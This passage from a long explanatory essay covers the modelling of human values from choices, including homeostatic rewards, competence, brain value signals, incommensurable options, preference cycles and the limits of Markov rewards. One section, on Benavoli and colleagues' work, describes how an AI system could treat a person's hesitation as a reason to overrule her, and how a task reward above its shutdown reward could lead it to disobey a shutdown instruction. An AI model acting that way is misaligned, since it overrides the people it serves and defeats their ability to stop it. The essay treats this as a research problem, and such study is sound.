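The model also accounts for some behaviour that seems to work against the body's needs. In one experiment, animals received a cue followed by an alcohol injection each day. Their temperature fell on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they received the cue without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, which briefly moves them away from the set point but keeps them closer to it once the alcohol takes effect.

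In another experiment, thirsty animals could peck a new key for water. One group got the water by mouth and the other through a tube into the stomach. Only the first group learned to use the key. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the reward depends on an estimate of $K$ from taste and feel, while fullness depends on the real amount. The estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy.

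To model overeating, they add a term $T$ for food that is especially tasty:

$$r = D(H) - D(H+K) + T.$$

If a slice of cake has the same effect on Ana's energy as the snack, but $T$ is 2 for cake, its reward at level 9 is 1 instead of −1, so she eats it although she is nearly full. Simulated agents with access to such food settled permanently above their set point. Keramati and Gutkin call this irrational because they judge behaviour by physiological stability. Someone who thinks the pleasure of cake is worth having for its own sake would count $T$ among Ana's values. The equation predicts the same behaviour either way, so inferring her values from it still requires the normative assumption.

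Most of the simulations reproduce known results, using parameters the researchers chose. A better test would be new predictions, such as that a portion's reward should rise, then fall, and finally become negative as the portion grows. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later extended the equations beyond the original examples to animals that lack salt.

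Hunger is an easy case, though, because it involves bodily variables that can be measured and that have something close to an ideal level. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) also traces values to an organism's need to maintain itself, but argues that nobody could write down a complete utility function. Even someone buying a household product might consider its price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment, and the weight of each can depend on the others. The number of combinations soon exceeds what any computer could evaluate. This is a good reason not to list human values by hand, but it doesn't rule out a useful model of one need, or a learned function that is only approximately right.

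### Competence and keeping options open

People also practise the piano, explore cities and solve puzzles when no bodily need is involved. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation. Self-determination theory, the most influential account of it, proposes three basic needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness. The theory was stated in words, and *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) tries to express the need for competence mathematically.

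In earlier work, the same group had found four meanings of "competence" in the theory's texts. Lintunen and colleagues looked for a reward formula from AI research to fit each meaning. The table gives a simplified version of one formula per meaning, with Ana at the piano as an example.

| Meaning | What the formula rewards | When Ana is rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance: seeing that one's actions have effects | The size of the change one causes, divided by the square root of how often one has been in the resulting situation | She presses keys and hears an unfamiliar sound |
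| Skill use | How easily one can tell from the situation which skill is in use | She is recognisably playing a waltz |
| Task performance | Closeness to a goal one has set | The piece sounds as she intended |
| Capacity growth | The rate at which one's success is improving | She makes fewer mistakes than last week |

These rewards can favor different choices. A piece that Ana has played perfectly for years earns the most for performance and nothing for growth, while hitting keys at random in a new way scores well only on effectance. The claim that Ana plays because she needs to feel competent is therefore not yet a definite prediction about what she will play.

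One of the systems they discuss chooses what to practise by learning progress, which is how fast the success rate is changing, up or down. Suppose Ana's success rate is rising by 20 points a week on a new piece, falling by 10 on one she has neglected, and steady on her scales. Apart from a small share of random choices, the system would spend two-thirds of its practice sessions on the new piece and a third on the neglected one. This is similar to Atkinson's idea of medium difficulty, but a piece she has played correctly half the time for months would get the highest motivation under Atkinson's formula and none under learning progress.

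Learning progress fits three of the four meanings, all except effectance, and Lintunen and colleagues take this as some support for treating competence as a single need. The support is weak, since they picked the formulas for their fit and can't say how doing well at a chosen task, a growing range of skills, and effectance are related. Formalizing the theory also revealed conditions that it leaves out. For example, a person must be able to distinguish their own effects from other changes, and one skill from another. When Robert White introduced effectance in 1959, he required the effects to be new to the person, but recent texts have dropped this requirement. Lintunen and colleagues have not tested the formulas on people, so they have shown what the theory could mean but not which version is true.

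Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, looks for a common principle behind three other formal accounts. One of them, empowerment, measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{P(A)} I(A;O), \qquad I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A).$$

Here $A$ is the agent's actions, $O$ is what it later observes, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly spread the possibilities are. If Ana can reliably make any of four dishes, her empowerment is 2 bits. If she instead has a vending machine whose four buttons each deliver a random dish, her empowerment is zero because she can't control which dish she gets. It is also zero if she can make only one dish.

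In active inference, an agent chooses plans that make its preferred observations likely and also teach it something about the world. It minimises

$$G = -\mathbb{E}[\log P(o)] - \text{expected information gain},$$

where $P(o)$ is high for observations the agent prefers, such as a normal body temperature. The maximum occupancy principle says that agents try to keep their future actions and situations as varied as possible. They eat because a dead agent has no further variety, so food is a means to exploration, when most theories would say the reverse.

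Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy all describe agents that maximise entropy within limits. Empowerment requires that outcomes stay under the agent's control, while in active inference the preferred observations set the limit. Maximum occupancy has no explicit limit, but Kiefer thinks the need to stay alive has the same effect.

This may well explain why people are curious and like to have options, but it explains little about what any particular person wants, because most of that is in the limits. Ana and a friend who hates cake could be equally keen to keep their options open and differ only in $P(o)$. Kiefer notes that in practice preferences of this kind can work like an explicit reward function. An analyst would have to infer these preferences from choices, with all the difficulties already described.

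### Looking for value in the brain

If the brain assigns each option a number and compares the numbers, researchers might be able to measure the values that choice models have to infer. Neuroscientists call such a number a common currency because it would put food, money and company on one scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that brain signals correlated with value caused so much excitement because economic models of choice assume such a scale.

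Many brain signals track value. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in two regions of the human brain tracks how much people value money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. One is the striatum, deep in the brain, and the other is a frontal area that includes the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Part of the frontal area also tracks the rate at which people trade money for the sight of attractive faces. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons in animals that respond to the smell of a juice, but less strongly once the animal has drunk its fill, much as the homeostatic model predicts.

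Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that these signals are values. They accept that the brain can calculate a value when it has to, but argue that it usually chooses without doing so. A person can choose an orange over a car because they are thirsty, or compare flats on price first and look at size only if the prices are close. Rules like the one for flats reproduce many known oddities of human choice without giving each option a total score.

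Hayden and Niv's main objection to the brain evidence is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that affects choice will correlate with the inferred value, including attention, arousal and the vigour of a movement. In one early experiment, a monkey's neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison than a value assigned to each option beforehand. Most experiments also use only a few rewards, so a group of neurons that only identified each reward could appear to rank them. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, their response to two new offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should match their response to one offer of 0.2 ml. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried it.

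Experiments that interfere with the brain give mixed evidence on whether values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex help cause choices. Electrical stimulation of the area can bias choices, which *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* takes as evidence that they do. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* points out that experiments that damaged or switched off the area have given conflicting results, and *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off its inner part had no effect. Neither kind of result is conclusive, because stimulation could affect choice by changing attention or the perceived identity of a reward, and other regions that carry similar signals could take over when one is silent.

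Hayden and Niv propose instead that people learn directly what to do. In a standard learning method called actor-critic, one part of the system computes whether an outcome was better than expected. If it was, another part makes the actions that preceded it more likely. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The system may end up always choosing the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. An observer who inferred values from its choices would conclude that the third action is better than the fourth, although they are equally good.

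Something similar seems to happen in people. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. Later they chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one. They tended to choose the losing option, which had been the right choice in its own pair. An analyst who fitted utilities to these final choices would conclude that people prefer occasional losses to occasional gains.

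If Hayden and Niv are right, a fitted utility function is often only a summary of what people do, as behaviourists about utility say. People could still care about things, since a system that learns what to do needs some signal of how well things went, and that signal could be closer to what matters to a person than the habits it produces. Hayden and Niv accept that adding up different rewards presupposes a shared scale, although the rewards need not be consistent in the way economists expect values to be.

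### Wanting and liking

Brain evidence suggests that "value" covers several things. *Economic and social values in the brain* reviews studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe, and distinguishes the value someone expects from a reward, the value that guides their decision, and the value they experience when they get it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge similarly distinguishes wanting, which is close to appetite or craving, from liking, which is close to how good something tastes. Different brain processes produce wanting and liking, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other.

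Wanting something and liking it usually go together. Rats normally dislike and avoid an intensely salty taste, but rats deprived of salt both want it and like it. They start to want it before they have tasted it in their deprived state, so they can't have learned from experience that they would now enjoy it. In addiction, however, a person may crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

Choices may reveal what people want but not what they enjoy, because wanting is what drives people to choose. If Ana enjoys fruit more than cake, but the smell of cake makes her want the cake more, an analyst who sees her choose it will infer that cake is better for her, just as they would if she took it because it was at the front of the fridge. Hayden and Niv note that neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes economic choices, have the same limitation because they define subjective value by what people choose.

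In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) offers the preliminary conjecture that a system that learns values should look mainly at liking, since wanting without liking is often a compulsion the person would rather not have. But some cases point the other way. Ana may want to sit with a dying relative and find every hour painful, yet few people would say that she doesn't value doing it.

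### Values as feelings attached to concepts

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state includes later rewards, so value spreads backwards from rewarding situations to those that lead to them. Sotala builds on this idea and proposes that human values are concepts that cover situations in which a person was rewarded before. The brain records the value of these concepts at least partly as affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with the concept, and people then care about the concept for its own sake. For example, Ana may have enjoyed her parents' praise for keeping promises as a child, and now feel good about being reliable when nobody is watching.

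Affect behaves in some ways like a value function. A person attacked on one street may feel afraid when they think of walking there again. Someone who refuses trips to the zoo because of the snakes may become anxious about zoos, and later about any occasion when a friend might suggest going to one. In one survey, the feelings that high-school students associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours, but the behaviours could equally have produced the feelings, since the survey shows only a correlation.

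A system using this definition would first work out what a person finds rewarding, including moral reactions and the satisfaction of being good at something. It would then map the person's feelings about different concepts and use the map to predict how they would judge new situations. Where feelings conflict, it could imitate how people often consider each side in turn until one feels right. The order in which people consider things can change the outcome, so there may be no single set of values for them to reach.

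Sotala suggests that the system could nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their present values allow it. This is risky because the system would then benefit from concluding that their values allow the change. As a safeguard, he proposes that the system also judge its own actions by the person's values, and not alter the person's mind if they would object.

*Desiderata for a Model of Human Values* (Sotala, 2015) lists what a good model should do, and Sotala finds his own model incomplete by those standards. It isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, leaves out much of deliberate moral reasoning, and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. This last gap matters most for Ana. A map of her feelings might show that she feels good about cake and bad about being someone who gives in to it, but her friends already knew that and still disagree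 about which feeling should count.

### Predicting choices without explaining them

Researchers can also train a program to predict what people do without modeling their motives. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote each experiment out as ordinary text. They then trained a language model made by Meta to fill in the participants' answers, and named the resulting model Centaur.

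For participants it had not seen, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised psychological models and 0.58 for the language model before training. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the untrained language model. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on some experiments outside its training data. In one of these, a game where people choose among three options with uncertain payoffs, its loss was 0.42. The specialised model's loss was 0.98, little better than the 1.10 for random guessing.

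Binz and colleagues then had Centaur play whole games using its own earlier answers, a harder test than predicting one choice at a time. In a game with two linked decisions, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever has worked, and many do a mixture. Centaur's simulated players showed a similar spread. Centaur also predicted people's choices much more accurately (64% correct) than those of artificial players with matching statistics (35%), so it has learned something specific to human behaviour.

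Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object to calling it a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say that it leads instead to a model of behaviour without any cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) tested several other language models on the game with two linked decisions. All of them beat the specialised psychological model, and Llama Maverick's loss was within 0.03 of Centaur's, which was not a statistically significant difference. If systems with different training fit people's choices about equally well, a good fit is poor evidence that any of them works as a person does.

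Some researchers combine psychological theory with machine learning. Ori Plonsky and colleagues used the predictions of a psychological theory of how people choose between gambles as extra inputs to a machine-learning program. The combined model won an open competition in 2018 to predict such choices, and later beat purely data-driven networks on a much larger set of choices. The theory evidently captures something true about risky choice that is hard to learn from data alone. But these results show only that the model predicts well, and there is no explanation for the program's corrections to the theory.

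The difference between predicting and explaining matters when circumstances change. A program trained on records that don't include hunger can't predict how a large lunch will affect Ana's choice that evening, however well it predicts her usual choices. The homeostatic model can, because it has a variable for how much she has eaten, but it doesn't apply to most of Centaur's 160 experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a program that predicted her choices perfectly would not show which of them were mistakes.

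Centaur's training data are also limited as evidence about values. In experiments like the game where participants make two linked decisions to find treasure on other planets, the experimenter decides what counts as success. The choices show how people pursue a goal they were given, but very little about which goals they would have chosen for themselves.

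## Whether values fit on a single numerical scale

The formulas for hunger, competence and craving differ on what motivates people, but nearly all of them assign each option a single number, as do the reward models that developers train on comparisons. Zeng and colleagues point out that this assumes preferences are complete (any two options can be ranked) and transitive (the rankings never form a cycle). Representing preferences over gambles also requires von Neumann and Morgenstern's other two conditions, continuity and independence, and assigning rewards to single steps requires one more, about time. If someone's values violate any of these conditions, no set of numbers can represent them fully, however good the data.

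### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose Ana, a pianist, has one job offer to teach music near her parents and another to tour with an orchestra. She knows a lot about both jobs and prefers neither. Then the school offers her slightly more money. Teaching with the raise is clearly better than teaching without it, so if the two jobs had been equal, she would now prefer to teach. But she may well be as torn as before. In that case the jobs were not equal, although neither was better.

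Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument and call such options incommensurable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies it to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled his choice. The same can happen when the stakes are low, as in a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

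The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks these cases reveal a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Goodman (2021) defends her view in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Chang argues that options on a par can still be compared, because people facing a hard choice often rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of them. When the other reasons don't settle the choice, a person can commit herself to an option, and the commitment becomes a new reason. If Ana decides to be someone who stays close to her family, her decision counts in favour of teaching from then on. Her log from before the decision could not have revealed which job she preferred, because she didn't yet prefer either.

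The main reply is that one job is better for Ana, or they are equally good, and she just can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet where only taste matters. Someone who has tried both knows how they taste to her, yet adding cream to the pie may not settle the choice. This is persuasive only if people can judge their own enjoyment very finely, which is doubtful. Another reply is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Each precise meaning of the word would rank the jobs, but the way Ana uses it doesn't determine which meaning applies.

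Choices alone rarely show which of these views is right. If the jobs had equal utility and the raise were worth 0.1 points, then under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, Ana would take the better-paid teaching job only 52% of the time. A complete ranking with some noise therefore produces the same hesitation. Researchers can learn more by letting people postpone a choice for a small fee, since someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tried this with gambles in 2006 and concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. The design separates incomplete preferences from indifference fairly well. It is less good at separating them from preferences people don't yet know they have, because people might also pay for time to work out what they want.

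Labellers who compare a chatbot's answers usually have to pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how forced choices like this could affect whether an AI system defers to people, as well as its accuracy. In their model, the system learns a person's utilities from her choices and can then act, leave the decision to her or do nothing. If she is fully rational, the system always leaves the decision to her. If she makes mistakes, it can be relied on to do so only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the system, because she may choose differently next time. The system could then treat her inability to compare the options as a reason to overrule her.

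Goodman concludes more broadly that machine learning can't resolve choices between options on a par, because it needs an objective that reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. He also concludes that inverse reinforcement learning can't recover values that people create only by choosing. His main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such systems, and three of the conditions behind them generally can't all hold at once. Goodman takes the competing definitions to be on a par, so people have to commit to one. But the conflict shows only that a designer must give something up, and one definition could still be better overall.

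Wang accepts that incommensurability is real but objects that Goodman doesn't say which kinds of AI he means or why a system needs to recognise hard choices. An assistant that could tell that Ana has no preference between the jobs could leave the decision to her. But it would need to distinguish her lack of preference from indifference, and Wang argues that systems built to optimise can't do this.

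### Cycles in a group and in one person

Transitivity fails most easily when several people's answers go into one dataset. Suppose three labellers rank a brief, a detailed and a cautious answer to the same question.

| Labeller | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Detailed | Cautious |
| Ben | Detailed | Cautious | Brief |
| Carla | Cautious | Brief | Detailed |

Two of the three prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to cautious, and two prefer cautious to brief. For the Bradley-Terry model to predict a two-thirds share, the winner's score must be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than the loser's. Going round the circle, the three differences would have to add up to $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$. But for any scores at all,

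$$(u_B - u_D) + (u_D - u_C) + (u_C - u_B) = 0.$$

No set of scores reproduces the data. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same figures to show that the problem remains even if the reward model can distinguish all the answers.

Each labeller's ranking in this example fits a utility function, and the cycle comes from counting their votes together. The cycle is therefore evidence against a single scale for the group, though each person's values could still fit on one.

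A single person can also produce a cycle by following a sensible rule. Suppose Ana compares flats as in Hayden and Niv's example, by rent first and by size only if the rents are close, which for her means within 100 coins. She sees a flat of 50 square metres for 900 coins, one of 60 for 960 and one of 70 for 1,020. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because the rents are close and the flat she prefers is larger. But she prefers the first to the third, because it is 120 coins cheaper. In 1969 Amos Tversky reported cycles of this kind in people choosing between gambles whose odds and prizes changed in small steps.

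One person's repeated choices can also form a cycle if her ranking changes over time. If Ana ranked the three answers her own way on some days, Ben's way on others and Carla's on the rest, her log would show the group's cycle even though her ranking was transitive every day. An analyst would need all three comparisons from the same sitting to tell a changing ranking from an intransitive one.

Some methods prevent cycles from appearing. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends one that, after every question, infers the preferences that follow from the answers so far. Once Ana has ranked the second flat above the first and the third above the second, the program records that she prefers the third to the first without having her compare them. This reduces the number of questions and guarantees that a ranking exists, but the answer she would have given to that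 comparison is never collected.

### Money pumps

The usual argument against circular preferences is that someone could exploit them. Suppose Ana rents the smallest flat and an agent offers her swaps. She pays 10 coins to move to the middle one, 10 more to move to the largest, and another 10 to return to the smallest. She is back where she started with 30 fewer coins, and the agent can offer the same swaps again.

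This gives Ana a reason to change her rule if somebody can offer her all the swaps and she considers them one at a time. But she could also foresee where the offers lead and refuse the first one. The argument is also about what would be prudent for her, whereas an analyst who wants to fit a utility function needs her preferences to be transitive already. That cyclic preferences can harm people is poor evidence that people don't have them.

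A similar argument against incomplete preferences is weaker. Ana might trade the teaching job and its raise for the orchestra, since she prefers neither, and then trade the orchestra for teaching without the raise, so she ends up losing the raise. But she didn't have to make either trade, and she can avoid the loss without a complete ranking if she remembers the options she has given up and never accepts anything worse than one of them.

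### Strict priorities and fair chances

Continuity rules out values with absolute priority, because it requires that a large enough chance of a lesser good can make up for a small enough risk to a greater one. Benavoli and colleagues want to drop this requirement for instructions to shut down. If obeying such an instruction is worth 100 points to an AI system, a task worth 101 gives it a reason to disobey. They propose a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

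The drawback of strict priority is that the lower value counts only when the options tie exactly on the higher one. If Ana gave her health strict priority, she would refuse any cake that raised her risk of illness by even one in a billion. Strict priority may be a good rule for a machine's off switch, but few human values seem to work that way.

The independence axiom can conflict with a preference for fairness. Suppose Ana has one concert ticket and two friends who want it equally. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick. Independence implies that the toss is no better than giving the ticket to either friend, because both outcomes are equally good. Ana can reply that winning a fair toss and simply being picked are different outcomes, even if the same friend gets the ticket. This restores the axiom by counting how the friend was selected as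 part of the outcome.

### What rewards for single steps can't express

A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the current step, for example on its state, action and next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such functions can express. They describe a task in several ways, the simplest being a list of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses that task if it makes all policies on the list equally good and every other policy worse.

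Suppose Ana wants cake on exactly one day of each weekend, and doesn't care which. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the value of cake on Saturday and Sunday, $f_1$ and $f_2$ for fruit, and include the discounting in these numbers. The two acceptable plans must tie for best, so $c_1 + f_2 = f_1 + c_2 = M$. Adding them together gives

$$(c_1 + c_2) + (f_1 + f_2) = 2M.$$

The rewards for cake on both days and fruit on both days therefore average $M$. Neither can exceed $M$, so both must equal it. Any reward function that makes both acceptable plans best also makes the unacceptable ones best. The same problem arises for a robot that may choose any direction but must then keep moving that way, if its state records only its position.

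Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward function or proves that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may not resemble what people want, but the failures evidently occur in more than a few contrived cases.

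A reward can capture Ana's preference for exactly one slice over the weekend if Sunday's state records what she ate on Saturday. The general solution is a reward that depends on the whole history, but this is hard to scale, because thirty evenings with a choice of two dishes already allow more than a billion histories. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) considers intermediate cases, such as completing sub-tasks in a set order, where a system needs to remember only how far it has got.

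*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports a 2023 proof by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that delaying two prospects by one step shrinks the difference between them by a factor $\gamma$, which may depend on what happens in that step. Ana's habit of ordering fruit in advance but taking cake on the day violates this axiom, because no positive factor can reverse a preference.

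*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds two kinds of task that Markov rewards can't generally express. The first involves caution about the total reward. Someone might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5, but no Markov reward ranks policies by a curved function of the original total. The second depends on what someone could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Ana might similarly value being free to leave a job that she never leaves.

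These limits depend on Skalse and Abate's strict requirement that the reward function rank every policy correctly. But for any single deterministic policy based on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy the best. Skalse and Abate defend their requirement by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

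### Sets of utilities and vectors of rewards

The simplest way to represent incomplete preferences is to use several utility functions and count one option as better only if all of them rank it higher. Suppose the orchestra scores 9 for music and 3 for home life, and teaching scores 4 and 8. Ana thinks music deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, but no particular figure in that range seems right to her. The raise adds 0.2.

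| Weight on music | Orchestra | Teaching | Teaching with the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

Teaching with the raise beats teaching without it at both weights, but neither version beats the orchestra at both, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The model also makes the testable prediction that a raise worth more than 1 point would settle the choice, because teaching would then win even at 60%. But the model doesn't show whether the range reflects ignorance, vagueness or parity, and Ana would need different help in each case. If she is ignorant, an assistant should find out more about the jobs. If the jobs are on a par, more facts won't settle the matter and she has to decide.

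*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that when a system must choose between options it can't rank, it has to apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, which isn't practical for every decision. That is a limitation, but an assistant could ask about important choices, such as careers, and choose at random for minor ones, such as holidays.

Many AI systems with several objectives avoid weighting them by keeping the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without losing on another. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the front, although nobody would find that choice hard. The front also looks the same whether someone is indifferent between two options or can't compare them. Limiting the weights to a reasonable range solves the first problem, because no weight in that range would make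 cake the better choice.

A system can also receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and combine them by a rule. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from special cases, a single reward therefore cannot represent rules that give one objective strict priority, require a minimum on one objective before pursuing another, or judge a policy by the objective on which it does worst. Under the last rule, Ana's best choice between practising and seeing her parents might depend on which she has neglected so far. Vector rewards allow these rules, but developers need special training methods, and someone has to choose the rule.

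### Letting people abstain, and learning without scores

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's chances of choosing each of two answers always add up to 1. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace it with a broader family of choice models in which the two chances can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the person declines to choose. They show that direct preference optimisation can use these models too.

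The model still restricts when people may abstain. If people would choose either a zoo or a maze over a library without hesitation, it assumes that they won't abstain between the zoo and the maze. This is plausible for an afternoon out, but it fails for Ana, who would take either music job over stacking shelves without hesitation and still can't choose between the two. The model therefore rules out the kind of abstention that makes the strongest case for incommensurability.

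One way to handle cycles is to give up scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers train a model to predict which of any two answers people prefer. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, as in the equilibrium of a game. With the three labellers' answers, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against this mixture, the brief answer ties with itself, wins two-thirds of comparisons with the detailed answer and wins one-third with the cautious one, for an average of one half. The method can handle any pattern of comparisons, but whichever answer the policy gives, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative. The method also counts a win the same whether the losing answer was slightly worse or terrible.

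Dong and colleagues split the error of any reward model into two parts. The first is the information lost when the model treats different answers as the same. The second, the agreement cost, is how far the remaining comparisons are from fitting any set of scores. A more detailed model reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing cycles.

Suppose a model distinguishes answers only by whether they are short, and the brief and cautious answers both are. Averaged over those two, the comparison with the detailed answer is even, so no cycle appears in the model's data and it predicts 50% for every comparison. If the model distinguishes all three answers, the cycle does appear, but its best prediction is still 50%. The total error is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases, though its source differs.

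In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at a medium level of detail. This can't always be true of the best possible fit, because a more detailed model can always reproduce the fit of a less detailed one. The rise in error at high levels of detail probably reflects how they fitted or restricted the scores. But the example shows that no amount of detail removes the cycle.

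### Utility over complete histories

A defender of utility can answer all these cases by describing the outcomes more specifically. Choosing the largest flat over the middle one is a different history from choosing it over the smallest, so Ana can value the two differently without any cycle. The same answer covers the coin toss and the weekend cake. The extreme version of this answer extends Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy reading to entire lives and assigns a utility of 1 to the histories Ana's behaviour produces and 0 to all others.

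The defence is correct, but it removes the predictions that made utility useful. If Ana prefers the middle flat to the smallest and the largest to the middle, an ordinary utility function predicts that she prefers the largest to the smallest, and her choice can prove it wrong. A utility function over histories can fit either choice. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are about 35 trillion possible patterns of strict choices. Only about 3.6 million of these, roughly one in ten million, come from a ranking, whereas utility functions over histories can fit all of them.

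An analyst can recover some predictions by limiting which parts of the history count. "Ana cares whether she had cake yesterday" is testable, and it still implies that Tuesday's weather won't affect her choice on Friday. But the analyst has to choose those limits, and Bernheim and Rangel faced the same problem with the timing of a choice. Here, the choice of limits determines whether Ana's rule for flats is a mistake that an assistant should correct.

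## Whether values have content that choices cannot reveal

Suppose Ana's choices fit a single scale, and the analyst knew both her beliefs and the formula she chooses by. The log of her choices could still leave out some of what she cares about. A value may be missing only because she has never faced a choice that involved it, in which case a different menu would reveal it. There may be other values that no menu would reveal but that she could explain if asked, and others that nothing she did or said could settle. Critics of choice data often show that something is missing from a particular log, then make the much stronger claim that choices can't reveal it at all.

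### Moral uncertainty

Two people can make the same choices even though one is unsure what she ought to value and the other isn't. Suppose Alice and Bob (not the pair in the poker game) both maximise expected utility perfectly. Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that animal suffering doesn't matter morally and a 30% chance that it does. Bob is sure of his values, which are a compromise that gives 70% of the weight to a utility function that ignores animals and 30% to one that counts them.

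| | Chicken | Lentils |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if animals don't matter | 10 | 6 |
| Utility if animals matter | 0 | 6 |

Both score chicken at $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$ and lentils at 6, so both order chicken. They would also agree on any other menu, because they maximise the same weighted sum. Then a moral philosopher convinces Alice that animals matter. She switches to lentils, while Bob carries on with chicken because he was never uncertain about the question. An assistant that had heard the philosopher's argument first should have served lentils to Alice and chicken to Bob, but their earlier choices gave it no way to tell them apart. Most people are probably like Alice on some questions and like Bob on others.

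An obvious objection is that Alice would try to learn the answer. If she could learn it before ordering, she would have chicken in the 70% case and lentils in the 30% case, for an average of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 = 8.8$. The answer is therefore worth up to 1.8 points to her and nothing to Bob. But the argument assumes that Alice cannot learn more. When nobody she could ask knows the answer, she behaves the same whether or not she wants it, and one such question is enough to create the problem. This defends the argument only for actual choices. Alice would pay for a reliable answer if someone offered one and Bob wouldn't, so a complete list of what each would do in every situation would distinguish them.

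A second reply is that a good enough model of Alice's mind would predict how she would respond to the philosopher. A program could learn such a model by watching her change her mind about another moral question. In principle, even watching her eat breakfast could help, since everything she does is evidence about how her brain works. The argument's proponent doesn't deny this, but points out that such a program would be treating Alice as a physical system and not just as an agent with a goal. That seems right, and it matters for the methods described so far. A program that looks only for the utility function that best explains someone's choices will return the same function for Alice and Bob, however clever it is, because it has no way to represent being unsure.

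An assistant that can talk to Alice has an easier job. It can tell her anything it learns about animals and see what she does. Otherwise, it should maximise the same weighted sum that she does, for the same reason. A person who handles moral uncertainty badly is a harder case. Suppose chicken scored −20 in the table's bottom row. Its average would fall to 1, and Alice ought to order lentils. If she acts only on the view she thinks likelier, she will still order chicken, and her log will look like that of someone who has never thought about animals.

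### Reasons and rules of conduct

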